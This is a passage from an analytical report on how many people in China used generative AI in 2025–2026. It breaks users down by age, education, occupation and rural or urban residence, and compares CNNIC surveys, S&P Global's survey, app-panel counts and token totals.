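CNNIC didn't publish a rate for each age group in December, but its age profiles of AI users and internet users can be used to calculate one. People in their twenties made up 21.3% of the 602 million AI users, or 128 million, and 12.8% of the 1.125 billion internet users, or 144 million. That means 89% of internet users in their twenties used AI. The table also shows rates for the other age groups, calculated the same way, and the rates that 王 and colleagues published for June 2024.

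| Age | AI users, December 2025 | Internet users, December 2025 | Rate among internet users, December 2025 (derived) | Rate among internet users, June 2024 (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or younger | 159 million | 204 million | 78% | 29.1% |
| 20–29 | 128 million | 144 million | 89% | 40.5% |
| 30–39 | 132 million | 208 million | 64% | 23.7% |
| 40–49 | 91 million | 181 million | 50% | 17.1% |
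| 50–59 | 61 million | 214 million | 28% | 10.4% |
| 60 or older | 31 million | 173 million | 18% | 5.4% |

The derived rates could be off by several points, and the rate for the youngest group is the least reliable because of doubts about how the survey reaches children. Still, no plausible error would close the gap between 89% and 18%.

That gap has grown in percentage points but shrunk as a ratio. In June 2024, people in their twenties were 35 percentage points ahead of people aged 60 or older, and by December 2025 they were 71 points ahead. Over the same period, they went from being 7.5 times as likely to use AI to five times as likely. The rate among older people more than tripled, while the rate among people in their twenties roughly doubled and now has little room left to rise.

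Most future growth must come from people aged 30 or older. In December, 523 million people were online but didn't use AI, and only about 61 million of them were under 30. Even if all 61 million had started using AI by mid-2026, reaching 702 million users would have required about 39 million new users aged 30 or older, not counting people who came online in between.

*Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage* (Cao, 2026) reported that AI use was already rising among middle-aged and older people in 2025. Between June and December that year, the number of users aged 40 or older grew by about 52 million, roughly half of the growth among people aged 20 or older.

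Men were a slight majority of AI users but a larger majority of internet users, at 51.2%. By the same calculation, about 53% of online men and 54% of online women used AI. A difference that small could easily be due to survey error, so men and women probably use AI at about the same rate.

### Education

Rates by education are harder to establish, because CNNIC's February report gave the education of AI users but not of internet users. The last published rates are from 2024. In June of that year, 王 and colleagues found that 44.0% of internet users with a college education used generative AI, compared with 14.1% of the rest. Over the next six months, the rate rose by three percentage points among the college-educated but fell slightly among people who had left school after junior secondary, so AI was then spreading mainly among graduates.

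CNNIC now argues that AI is making digital life more inclusive, citing 370 million users with a secondary education or less. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to 159 million of them are 19 or younger, and many of those are still at school. These students count as having little education even if their parents are highly educated.

Excluding users under 20, however, strengthens the case for CNNIC's view. Newsgd reported that 37.5% of users had a college education in June 2025, which works out to 193 million people. By December the number of college-educated users had risen 20%, to 232 million. Over the same six months, the number of users aged 20 or older without a college education rose 43%, from about 148 million to 211 million. This calculation treats everyone under 20 as not college-educated, which is slightly wrong because some 18- and 19-year-olds are at college. Correcting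 for them would narrow the difference in growth but is unlikely to reverse it.

AI seems to have spread faster among less educated adults in late 2025, but they started from a much lower level. The published figures don't show how far behind they still are.

### Occupation

Students made up 30.1% of users, or about 181 million people. That is more than the number of users under 20, so at least 22 million students must have been 20 or older. University courses may be part of the reason they use AI, since 38.1% of students in higher education said that their major or some of their classes were related to AI.

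| Occupation | Share of AI users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30.1% | 181 million |
| Company managers and office staff | 16.2% | 98 million |
| Self-employed people and freelancers | 14.2% | 85 million |
| Retired or not working | 14.0% | 84 million |
| Professional and technical staff | 7.6% | 46 million |
| Staff of party, government and public institutions | 5.2% | 31 million |
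| Shop and service workers | 3.3% | 20 million |
| Farm, forestry and fishery workers | 2.3% | 14 million |
| Rural migrant workers | 1.9% | 11 million |
| Factory workers | 1.3% | 8 million |
| Other | 3.9% | 23 million |

Of the 84 million users who were retired or not working, at least 53 million were under 60, since only 31 million users of any occupation were 60 or older. These younger users probably include homemakers, jobseekers and people who retired in their fifties.

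Farm workers, migrant workers and factory workers together made up only 5.5% of users. This probably means few of them use AI, but it isn't certain because CNNIC published no matching breakdown for internet users. The categories also overlap, since a villager who works in a Shenzhen factory could be either a migrant worker or a factory worker.

Cao quoted the February report as saying that AI's users had expanded "from specialized technicians to the general public". It is fair to say that the general public now uses AI, since professional and technical staff are about one user in 13. But the claim that users started out as specialized technicians is doubtful, because as early as June 2024, 29.1% of internet users under 20 had used generative AI, and few of them can have been technicians.

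In December, 13.9% of employed internet users described their work as related to AI, up 3.1 percentage points in six months. Many office workers who use a chatbot evidently either don't think this makes their work related to AI or use it mostly outside work.

### The 800 million who were not users

About 802 million people in China were not AI users in December 2025. Nearly two-thirds of them were already online, so lack of internet access doesn't explain why that group didn't use AI.

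Why some people who are online don't use generative AI is mostly unknown. CNNIC publishes the reasons people give for staying offline, but none for being online and not using AI. In the first half of 2024, many people didn't know the products existed. 王 and colleagues found that 350 million people had heard of them and 230 million had used one, so about two-thirds of those who knew of them had tried one. The publicity around DeepSeek in 2025 must have made lack of awareness a much less common reason.

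Lack of skill is another possible explanation. CNNIC asked internet users how well they could do things such as copy and paste text, link a bank card to an app, or judge whether information online was true. Among those in their twenties, 80.3% were proficient in at least one skill, compared with 20.3% of those aged 60 or older. These percentages are close to the derived rates of AI use, 89% and 18%. But typing a question into Doubao takes little skill, so the similarity may only mean that school and office work lead young people both to learn digital skills and to use AI.

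### People who are offline

CNNIC put the share of offline people who are 60 or older at 53.6%, but it is unclear from the wording whether that is a share of all 279 million people offline or only of the 216 million aged six or older. The number of older people offline is therefore either about 150 million or about 116 million.

The uncertainty makes little difference to the rate of AI use. Adding the 173 million older people who were online gives a total of 289 to 323 million people aged 60 or older, of whom 31 million, or about one in ten, used AI. Among everyone younger than 60, including infants, the rate was already between 51% and 53%. The national rate of 42.8% combines these two very different groups, and more than half of the younger one was using AI at least six months before mid-2026.

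The most common reason people gave for being offline was that they didn't understand computers or the internet.

| Reason for being offline | Share of people offline aged six or older |
|---|---|
| Don't understand computers or the internet | 47.9% |
| Limited literacy, such as not knowing pinyin | 30.2% |
| No computer or other device | 19.5% |
| Too old or too young | 19.2% |
| No need or no interest | 14.0% |
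| Physical difficulty | 7.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give several reasons. Most people type Chinese on a phone using pinyin, which spells the language in Roman letters. A person who never learned pinyin can speak to an AI assistant instead, and CNNIC suggests that such technology can help older people, disabled people and people with little schooling get online.

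The idea is plausible, especially for the 30.2% who cited literacy. But CNNIC's evidence for it is the growing number of older and less educated AI users, all of whom were already internet users, so it doesn't show that AI has brought anyone online. A voice assistant also can't help a person without a suitable phone, and someone who finds the internet baffling would still have to install the app or get a relative to do it.

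No single incentive stood out when CNNIC asked what would persuade people to go online. The most popular answer was easier contact with family, at 23.3%, followed by access to professional information (20.9%), devices that are easier to use (19.3%) and help in earning more (18.9%). Free training, the natural remedy for not understanding computers, drew 17.6%.

The offline population shrank by 22 million in 2025. The number of internet users rose by only 17 million, so roughly 5 million of the decline came from a fall in the total population. Because so many people who are offline are old, their number will keep falling even if none of them goes online.

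### City and countryside

In December 2025, 85.1% of people in towns and cities were online, compared with 69.5% of people in the countryside. The gap of 15.6 percentage points was down from 23.7 four years earlier. Based on these rates, about 138 million people in the countryside were offline. They made up roughly half of all people offline in China, although the countryside has less than a third of the population.

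A lack of digital skills is now a bigger obstacle in rural areas than coverage or price. Among internet users, 57.8% of those in towns and cities were proficient in at least one digital skill, compared with 33.2% of those in the countryside. Every township and 95% of administrative villages have 5G, and CNNIC calculates that fixed and mobile broadband together cost 2.6% of the average rural resident's disposable income, down from 17.9% ten years ago.

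CNNIC gives no figure for rural AI use, but it can be roughly estimated. If rural internet users were as likely as urban ones to use AI, about 37% of the rural population and 46% of the urban population would use it, with the gap due only to unequal internet access. The rural figure is probably too high, given the difference in skills. If AI use differed between rural and urban internet users in the same proportion as skills, the rates would be about 24% and 52%.

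Both pairs are estimates, and the second depends heavily on the assumption that AI use follows skills as closely between places as it does between age groups. But even in the first, AI use is much lower in the countryside, and the second would mean that most city dwellers used AI by the end of 2025 while three in four villagers didn't. CNNIC could replace both with measured figures, since its survey already separates rural and urban internet users. Migrant workers would complicate the result, because anyone who has spent most of the past half year in a city counts as urban, even if their home and children are in a village.

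## What people use AI for

In December 2025, 76.0% of China's generative AI users told CNNIC they used it to answer questions. Almost half used it for images or video, and about one in ten used it for code. The table shows all seven uses CNNIC listed, next to the results of its June 2025 survey. The numbers of people are the shares multiplied by the total number of users at the time.

| Use | June 2025 | December 2025 | People, June 2025 | People, December 2025 |
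|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 80.9% | 76.0% | 417 million | 457 million |
| Images or video | 33.0% | 47.8% | 170 million | 288 million |
| Text | 36.0% | 37.6% | 185 million | 226 million |
| Work summaries, minutes or slides | 29.7% | 32.5% | 153 million | 196 million |
| Everyday assistance | 30.0% | 30.6% | 155 million | 184 million |
| Entertainment | 23.6% | 30.1% | 122 million | 181 million |
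| Code | 10.3% | 10.8% | 53 million | 65 million |

The December shares add up to about 265%, so people could evidently choose several answers, and the average user chose between two and three. Although 76.0% of users chose question answering, it made up only 29% of all answers. Neither figure is its share of total use, because heavy and occasional users count equally.

The ranking also depends on how CNNIC divides the list. Asking questions is one broad category, but making things is split into four: images, text, work documents and code. CNNIC doesn't publish how much these four overlap. If everyone who used AI for work documents also chose text, 37.6% of users did some kind of writing with AI. If nobody chose both, 70.1% did. For all four categories combined, the figure could be anywhere from 47.8% to 100%, so quite possibly more people used AI to make something than to answer a question.

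Some of the categories are less professional than they sound. About 196 million people used AI for work summaries, minutes or slides, but only 175 million users (29.0%) were managers, office workers, professionals or public-sector staff. So at least 21 million people in other occupations used AI for such documents, and probably more, since it is unlikely that everyone in those four groups did. Many were probably students preparing slides for class.

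More people used AI for coding (65 million) than there were professional and technical staff using AI for any purpose (46 million). Students learning to program probably account for much of the difference, although some respondents may have counted asking for help with a spreadsheet formula as coding.

### The date of the 76.0%

The top four shares CNNIC announced in September 2026 are identical to December's, so CNNIC probably reused the December answers. Neither CCTV News nor CNNIC's foreword gives a survey date that would confirm this.

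CNNIC also reused survey results in its 2025 edition, including the age and education shares that Newsgd reported. This caused no problem because those results and the total announced with them, 515 million users, were both from June 2025. In 2026, the total is for the middle of the year but the percentages are probably six months older, so multiplying them gives a number that no survey supports.

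Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) gave 36% for work summaries, minutes and presentations, while CCTV News and People's Daily both gave 32.5%. The 36% is probably a slip, since Yicai rounded CNNIC's other three figures correctly. If it were right, at least one answer would have changed since December.

In December, 76.0% of users asked AI questions. That was 457 million people, according to CNNIC figures reported by Cao, or about a third of China's population. If the share had stayed the same, 532 million of the 700 million users in mid-2026 would be asking AI questions. But the share had fallen by 4.9 percentage points in the second half of 2025. Another fall of that size would give about 498 million people, while a return to the June 2025 level would give about 566 million. The number has almost certainly grown since December, because the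 share would have had to drop to about 65% to cancel out the growth in users, but the size of the increase is unknown.

### What changed during 2025

The share of users who asked questions fell between June and December 2025, but their number rose by about 41 million. For every other use, both the share and number of users rose, and the average number of uses per person increased from 2.4 to 2.7.

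The mix of people in the survey may explain part of the fall. Students went from 37.8% of AI users in June to 30.1% in December, and they presumably ask AI a lot of questions. But even if every student asked questions in both surveys and everyone else's habits stayed the same, the smaller proportion of students would have lowered the overall share asking questions by only 2.4 points, about half of the actual fall. The rest may be a real change or one of the shifts of several points that CNNIC's survey sometimes shows for no obvious reason.

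Use of AI for images and video grew most, from 33.0% to 47.8% of users, or by about 118 million people. Some of this growth may come from a change in wording. CNNIC called the category "generating" pictures and videos in June and "generating or processing" them in December. Someone who used AI only to remove a stranger from a photo fits the December category but arguably not the June one.

The wording probably doesn't explain the whole jump. CNNIC broadened its labels for work documents and code in a similar way, but those categories grew by only 2.8 and 0.5 points. The tools were also improving quickly. CNNIC had noted in its June report that video models such as Kling, from the short-video company Kuaishou, let ordinary people make professional-looking clips from simple instructions.

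CNNIC doesn't say what kinds of images and videos people made. The authorities objected to some of them. *7亿用户之后* reports that major video platforms removed nearly 13,000 videos in September 2026 in a campaign against crude AI parodies of classic dramas. That is far too few to show what 288 million people were making.

That article also concluded that users' expectations were moving from asking questions to getting things done. It cited CNNIC's finding that people used general AI assistants and AI office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier. But most people would use a general assistant to ask questions, so heavier use could mean more questions. The survey instead shows that images and entertainment gained the most between June and December 2025, while everyday assistance rose by just 0.6 points.

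### What counts as answering a question

CNNIC doesn't define "answering questions", so each person surveyed by phone has to decide what it means. Looking up the height of a mountain clearly counts. A pupil who photographs a maths problem and asks DeepSeek for the solution is also asking a question, but is really using AI to do homework. Someone who asks "Can you write a polite letter to my landlord?" wants a piece of writing, and might reasonably choose answering questions, text or both.

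People don't seem to have counted every message to a chatbot as using AI to answer questions. In December, 24.0% of users didn't say that they used AI for this, but only 14.0% hadn't used a standalone AI app. So at least 10.0% of users, or 60 million people, had used such an app but didn't choose this answer. Some of them may have used only picture or video apps. Others may count only requests for facts as questions, and not requests for advice or help with wording.

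"Everyday assistance" is just as vague. Of all AI users, 41.4% had used the assistant built into their phone or other mobile device, but only 30.6% said they used AI for everyday assistance. So at least one user in ten had used a built-in assistant without calling that everyday assistance.

The main use can sound more like chatting in English than in Chinese. Xinhua called it using AI as "a conversation tool" in its English story, but its Chinese story used a term that means "intelligent question answering", which is closer to search. The difference matters because CNNIC contrasted the two in its June 2025 report, where it wrote that AI products had completed the change from conversation tools to search engines and that the great majority of the leading ones could search the web. Many of the 457 million people were probably asking AI things they would once have typed into Baidu.

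Health is probably another large part of the category. CNNIC noted that Ant Afu, a health app from the payments company Ant Group, had more than 30 million monthly users in December 2025. People also ask general chatbots about their health, so the total number who ask AI about it is probably much higher. A question about the right dose of a medicine and one about a film's release date count equally toward the 76.0%, so the figure doesn't measure how much people depend on the answers.

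The list has no category for companionship, either. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening because they are lonely would have to choose entertainment, everyday assistance or answering questions, none of which describes that use well. People are also unlikely to tell a telephone interviewer about misuse. *7亿用户之后* reports that Chinese police handled more than 170 cases of rumours made with AI tools in the first half of 2026.

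### S&P Global's survey of three countries

S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) offers a comparison that doesn't rely on China's official statistics. The American company surveyed online adults in China, India and South Korea that year and asked those who used AI what they used it for.

| Use, as a share of AI users | China | India | South Korea |
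|---|---|---|---|
| Researching topics and answering general questions | 49% | 62% | 61% |
| Writing or editing emails, résumés and reports | 48% | 64% | 25% |
| Images or video | 31% | 52% | 21% |
| Code | 16% | 39% | 13% |
| Companionship | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |

In S&P's survey, asking questions was also the most common use in China, but it led writing by only one percentage point. S&P doesn't give its sample size, but even if it had surveyed 10,000 AI users in China, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the two uses were effectively tied. In CNNIC's survey, twice as many people chose answering questions as chose text.

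The two surveys also differ on how common question answering is, at 76.0% in CNNIC's and 49% in S&P's. S&P left out children, who probably use AI for homework, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if every user under 20 in CNNIC's survey asked AI questions, the share among older users would still be about 67%, far above S&P's figure.

The wording is a better explanation. "Researching topics and answering general questions" sounds more demanding than "answering questions", and a person who asks how long to boil an egg may not think of it as research. Two similar questions in S&P's own survey also produced different results. More than half of AI users in China said they go directly to AI tools when they want an answer to a question, but only 49% said they use AI for research and general questions.

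For code, age could account for most of the difference between the surveys. If none of CNNIC's users under 20 had used AI for code, the rate among older users would have been 14.7%, close to S&P's 16%. Some teenagers do write code, so the real rate among older users was below 14.7%.

S&P also seems to have reached unusually keen users. It found that 89% of online adults in China had used AI in the past year. Based on CNNIC's December figures, the rate was about 48% among internet users aged 20 or older. S&P asked several months later and about a longer period, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 41 points. It also found that 24% of AI users in China pay for at least one AI tool, which is high for a country where the leading chatbots are free. If S&P's respondents were richer or more likely to work in offices than the average user, that would help explain why so many used AI for emails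 and reports.

Among the Chinese respondents, 51% used AI both for work and in their personal lives, a larger share than in India or South Korea. Only 10% to 15% of respondents in each country used it for work alone. CNNIC's list doesn't separate work from personal use, because people can use AI to answer questions, write text or make images for either purpose.

The ranking of uses is safer to compare across the three countries than the percentages. Indian respondents reported higher rates of almost every use, including coding, for which 39% used AI. This may reflect India's large software industry, but S&P may also have reached more specialists there, or people in India may tend to choose more answers from a list. These explanations are less likely to account for differences in ranking. In South Korea, far more people used AI for questions than for writing, and S&P suggests that some employers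 there think badly of résumés written with AI. In China and India, the two uses were about equally common.

The companionship figure is the most striking result. If about a quarter of AI users in China use it for company, CNNIC's list leaves out a use more than twice as common as coding. The share among all users could be quite different because of the people S&P seems to have surveyed, but it is unlikely to be very small.

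### Records of conversations

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to say, but companies that run chatbots can classify the actual conversations. The best-known early example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues). The study used software to sort about a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no researcher had to read them.

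They found that people asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, making this the most common use by this method too. In about 40% they wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code. In the remaining 11% they did neither, for example when they were just chatting.

Chatterji and colleagues also separated some uses that CNNIC combines in one category. They counted tutoring and health advice as practical guidance, and looking up facts as seeking information. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Tutoring made up about 10% of messages, and programming 4.2%.

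Surveys count people and conversation records count messages, so the two methods can rank the same uses differently even when everyone reports their use accurately. If 76 of 100 users each ask two questions a week and 11 each send 50 messages a week about code, a survey would rank questions ahead of code, 76% to 11%. Conversation records would rank code first, with 550 messages to 152 for questions.

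Something that many people do only rarely can rank higher in a survey than in message records. Nearly half of China's AI users said they used AI for images or video, but someone who makes one birthday card in six months counts as a user in the survey and adds only a message or two to the records. Images could easily be the second most common use by number of people but a minor one by number of messages.

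Survey respondents also classify their own requests, while studies of records use software to classify them. A student who has an essay rewritten might tell an interviewer that the AI answered a question, while the software would file the conversation under writing. Software can also detect uses that people forget or would rather not mention, but it can't always identify the purpose. For example, a question about chest pain could come from a patient, a medical student or a novelist.

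Each company's records cover only its own product. Chatterji and colleagues studied ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which don't include the work programmers do in separate coding tools. That is one reason the share for programming was so low. A survey can cover every product a person uses, including the assistant on their phone.

The ChatGPT results may not apply to China, because they are from mid-2025 or earlier and ChatGPT isn't among the services allowed there. ByteDance and DeepSeek have the conversations that would show how much of China's question answering is homework, health advice or ordinary search. An analysis of them would have to include young people to be comparable with CNNIC's results. Chatterji and colleagues left out users under 18, while more than a quarter of China's AI users in December 2025 were 19 or younger.

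## How often and how long people use AI apps

People in China who use standalone AI apps open them about three times a day on average, for a total of six minutes. In mid-2026, 499 million people opened an AI-native app (one built around an AI model, such as Doubao) at least once a month, according to QuestMobile's records of app use. They averaged 92.7 uses and 183 minutes a month, as TechNode (2026) reported. CNNIC's total of 700 million users doesn't measure how often people use AI.

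### How an app panel works

An app measurement panel is a sample of devices, mostly phones, with software that records which app is on the screen and for how long. The measurement company calculates the share of phones that opened a given app during the month, then scales it up to the whole market. Suppose QuestMobile had a million phones in its sample and 389,000 of them opened an AI-native app in June. It would apply that 38.9% to the 1.282 billion monthly users it counts on China's mobile internet, which gives 499 million. In practice, a company also has to correct for having too many phones of one brand or from one region.

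To avoid counting people twice, the company counts each phone once in the total, however many AI apps are used on it. It has a harder time telling when one person uses two phones or two people share one. Panels also tend to have less data on iPhone use, because Apple doesn't let an app track what people do in other apps.

QuestMobile advertises more than 160 indicators, including installations and users' locations, but its description of the database doesn't include the number of phones or the methods for scaling up the results and removing duplicates. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* lists Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among the company's customers. They know how many users their own apps have, which should discourage large errors, but they also pay QuestMobile, which ranks those apps.

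QuestMobile may count some people twice. Its total of 1.282 billion users is 161 million higher than CNNIC's count of mobile internet users in December 2025. 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) reports that QuestMobile gave WeChat alone 1.154 billion monthly users, more than everyone CNNIC found online. People with second phones could explain the difference. If they inflate the AI figures in the same proportion, the 499 million users would be about 436 million people.

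But CNNIC's survey could be wrong instead. CNNIC reports a higher share of people online for the UN telecoms agency's indicator, and that share equals about 1.289 billion people, almost the same as QuestMobile's total.

### Monthly users in 2026

Doubao had more than twice as many users as any other AI-native app in mid-2026. The table compares the apps' user numbers from then with the September figures in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026).

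| QuestMobile figure | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-native apps | 499 million | 546 million |
| Doubao | 382 million | 419 million |
| Qwen | 167 million | 158 million |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 123 million |
| Uses per user per month | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Minutes per user per month | 183 | 173.5 |

TechNode dated the earlier figures to May, while 杨 gave the same 499 million for June. *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026) reported that QuestMobile counted 537 million in August, so the total was still growing slowly in the autumn.

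The three leading apps' user counts add up to 679 million in mid-2026, 180 million more than the total for all AI-native apps. Someone who used all three would account for two of the extra 180 million, so at least 90 million people used more than one of these apps. If nobody used all three, the number was at least 180 million. CNNIC's total is unrelated to the three apps' September figures, which happen to add up to exactly 700 million.

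Other panels give very different numbers. Analysys, a Chinese data company, collects user data through its own monitoring app, Qianfan, according to *行業概覽* (2024), the industry overview in a Hong Kong listing document. It counted 577 million monthly AI app users in July 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*. A third tracker, Xsignal, had much higher figures for the leading apps, according to 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*.

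| Monthly users | Analysys, July | QuestMobile, mid-2026 | Xsignal, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 338 million | 382 million | 529 million |
| Qwen | 145 million | 167 million | 177 million |

Xsignal's figure for Doubao is 57% higher than Analysys's for the same month, so none of these figures is reliable as an exact count of people. Analysys has a higher total than QuestMobile despite lower figures for both apps, so its total probably includes more kinds of AI app.

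The panels agree much more closely on growth than on total users. Analysys found 86.8% more users than a year earlier, and QuestMobile found 85.4% more. A panel that overcounts users in both years can still get the growth rate right, so the near doubling is more trustworthy than any of the totals.

### From 499 million to 700 million

CNNIC's total is about 200 million higher than QuestMobile's, mainly because it covers six months instead of one and includes every kind of generative AI product, not just AI-native apps. CNNIC's breakdown by product type for December 2025 helps explain the difference.

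| Type of product | Share of AI users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone app | 86.0% | 518 million |
| Assistant built into a phone or other mobile device | 41.4% | 249 million |
| Website | 33.7% | 203 million |
| Desktop program | 24.7% | 149 million |
| AI feature inside another mobile app | 22.8% | 137 million |

The shares add up to about 209%, so the average user had used about two types. Most people who used a phone assistant or a website must also have used an app. Only the 14.0% who hadn't used an app can help explain why CNNIC's total is higher.

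At that rate, about 98 million people in mid-2026 had used AI only in other ways. The 604 million app users were 105 million more than QuestMobile counted in a single month. The two counts would agree if about one in six app users didn't open an AI app that month, which is easy to believe, since many people probably turn to a chatbot only when they have a question.

But no published figure shows how many people go a month without using the apps, so the data leave about half of the gap unexplained. If QuestMobile's 499 million users are really 436 million people, the unexplained part grows to 168 million, and more than one in four app users would have to go the month without using one, which is possible but less likely.

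The gap was much wider in June 2025, when QuestMobile's count of monthly AI-native app users was about 52% of CNNIC's total, compared with 71% in mid-2026. Monthly app users rose by about 230 million over the year, while CNNIC's total rose by about 187 million. Some people who had used AI only occasionally or through other products must have started opening an app every month, though CNNIC may also have counted too many users in 2025 or too few in 2026.

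### AI that people don't ask for

QuestMobile's figures for other AI products are far higher than CNNIC's. In September 2026, QuestMobile counted 783 million monthly users of phone makers' AI apps and 639 million users of AI features inside other apps. CNNIC estimated from people's answers to a December survey that about 249 million had used a phone assistant in the past half year and 137 million had used an AI feature inside another app.

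The difference is too large for nine months of growth to explain. Phones now run some AI features automatically, which QuestMobile calls "unconscious triggering". Xiaobu Suggestions, which offers OPPO phone owners services it predicts they will want, had 115 million monthly users in September, and a similar feature on vivo phones had 62 million. An owner who glances at a suggestion is unlikely to tell an interviewer that they use generative AI, and it is doubtful that glancing at one counts as using it.

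Time spent is a better guide to which products people choose to use. In December 2025, users of AI-native apps spent an average of 143.2 minutes on them. The average was 34.7 minutes for AI features inside other apps. For phone makers' assistants, which hundreds of millions of people have, it was only 5.7 minutes, or about 11 seconds a day.

QuestMobile's broadest category is even less suitable as a count of AI users. QuestMobile counted 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants of all kinds in September, more than the number of people CNNIC found online. That figure shows how widely companies have distributed AI, while CNNIC's lower number is closer to how many people know they have used it.

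### Three uses and six minutes a day

The average use of an AI-native app lasts about two minutes (183 minutes a month divided by 92.7 uses), roughly half the average for all apps on Chinese phones. Two minutes is enough to ask a question and read the answer, which fits CNNIC's finding that answering questions is the most common use.

Few people use AI for six minutes every day. Doubao had 181 million daily users at the end of September and 419 million monthly users. If that daily figure was typical of the month, the average user opened Doubao on about 13 days out of 30. According to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026), Doubao's users averaged 72.0 uses and 132.5 minutes in September, or between five and six uses and about ten minutes on each day they opened it. Qwen had 29 million daily users and 158 million monthly users, so by the same calculation its average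 user opened it on five or six days.

Even these averages may hide large differences between people. If one person in ten used AI apps for an hour a day and the other nine hardly used them, the average would still be about 180 minutes a month. QuestMobile's published figures don't include the median, which would show how much a typical user differs from the average. They also don't show how many of the 499 million depend on AI and how many barely use it.

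Doubao accounted for about 59% of the time people spent on AI-native apps in September, calculated by multiplying users by average minutes per user. DeepSeek had less than a third as many users, but they spent slightly longer on it than Doubao's did, averaging 136.7 minutes a month. DeepSeek's users spent 9.5% more time on it than in the previous quarter, while Doubao's spent 7.8% less.

Uses per user and minutes per user both fell slightly between mid-2026 and September. QuestMobile attributes the fall to fading excitement about AI agents and argues, generously, that the users who remain are more valuable. School holidays are another possible cause, since many AI users are students. Xsignal found that Doubao's study app lost 40% of its users in July, although Analysys reported that AI education apps grew that summer.

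### AI and short video

Chinese phone users spent nearly 100 times as long on short video as on AI apps in December 2025. CNNIC's February report, which uses QuestMobile's data, gives only the growth in time spent on each, but the totals can be calculated from that. Time on short video rose by 9.43 billion hours, or 14.1%, from December 2024, so the total grew from about 66.9 billion hours (9.43 ÷ 0.141) to about 76.3 billion.

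| Time spent in the month | December 2024 | Increase | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short video | 66.9 billion hours | 9.43 billion hours (14.1%) | 76.3 billion hours |
| AI apps | 0.29 billion hours | 0.51 billion hours (176.7%) | 0.80 billion hours |

The yearly increase in time spent on short video was about 12 times the total time spent on AI apps. Divided among the 1.074 billion short-video users in CNNIC's survey, total short-video time comes to more than two hours a day per person. Users of AI-native apps spent less than five minutes a day on them.

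AI's share of mobile internet time has grown since then but is still small. In September 2026, 546 million users spent an average of 173.5 minutes each on AI-native apps. That is about 1.6 billion hours in total, roughly double the December figure, and around 0.65% of the 243 billion or so hours people spent on the mobile internet that month.

However, time spent is a poor measure of how useful AI is, because someone who asks Doubao to write a letter wants to finish sooner, while someone watching videos may want to pass the time. Search is a fairer comparison than short video, because people use search and AI apps for many of the same things. QuestMobile found that users of search apps opened them 21.7% less often in 2026 than in August 2025 and spent 17.2% less time on them.

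### How fast use is growing

CNNIC found that uses of general AI assistants and AI office tools had more than doubled in a year, CCTV News reported. QuestMobile's figures suggest that this happened both because more people used AI and because each person used it more often. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of monthly users of AI-native apps rose by 82.1% and uses per user rose by 59.3%. These increases imply that total uses nearly tripled, from about 17 billion a month to 48 billion.

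New users accounted for slightly more of this growth than heavier use did. But late adopters usually use a technology less than early ones, which should have pulled the average down, so existing users probably increased their use by more than 59.3%. The agreement with CNNIC is only weak confirmation, because CNNIC often uses QuestMobile's data and may have done so here.

App records also suggest that user growth picked up in 2026, which CNNIC's totals couldn't settle. Dividing the 0.80 billion hours spent on AI apps in December 2025 by 143.2 minutes per user gives about 335 million monthly users, if both figures cover the same apps. The number of users would then have risen by about 66 million in the second half of 2025 and about 164 million in the first half of 2026.

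Growth in app use therefore seems to have sped up. Analysys found the largest monthly rise, 22.1%, in February, when companies were running their Spring Festival promotions. People who came only for a reward soon fall out of a monthly count, though they stay longer in a six-month one, and QuestMobile's total was still rising in September. Most of the gain has lasted, even though some of the newcomers may have left and been replaced by others.

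### Company figures and tokens

Companies also publish their own figures, but they choose what to count. JD Health reported that its AI medical agents had served more than 50 million users since launch, while Weibo reported more than 70 million monthly users for its AI search in the third quarter of 2025. These two numbers aren't comparable, because a cumulative total can't fall even if everyone stops using the product. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing in H1* (2026) reported that Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users, but this matches QuestMobile's number and is probably not a separate count.

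AI companies increasingly report usage in tokens, the units of text a model processes, each usually a word or part of a word. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, announced in June 2026 that its Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that total by the Doubao app's 181 million daily users in September would give about a million tokens per person, more text than *War and Peace*. That is far more than anyone could read or write in ten minutes, so the total is a poor measure of how much people use the app.

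Most of those tokens must come from uses other than chatting in the app. Businesses send text to the models through Volcano Engine, often automatically. A shop's customer-service system, for example, can run all day without its owner opening Doubao. Models also use tokens for reasoning that users never see. 杜 and 罗 noted that AI is spreading from answering questions to programming, research and agents, which need more rounds of reasoning per task.

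One person can use as many tokens as thousands of others. A short question and answer might take 500 tokens. An agent that works on a 20,000-token document in 50 steps, rereading the whole document at each step, would process a million tokens for one user's request, as many as 2,000 short questions and answers.

Token totals can grow far faster than the number of users. By June 2025, China's daily use had grown more than 300-fold in a year and a half, to over 30 trillion tokens. In the last 12 months of that period, CNNIC's count of AI users slightly more than doubled, from 230 million to 515 million.

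Tokens are more useful for judging how much computing capacity a company needs. After Moonshot AI released its K3 model in July 2026, monthly users of its Kimi app rose 62% to 42 million, according to Xsignal. Requests exceeded the company's expectations, and on 19 July it stopped selling new consumer subscriptions so it could keep serving existing subscribers.

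## Independent estimates for China and figures for other countries

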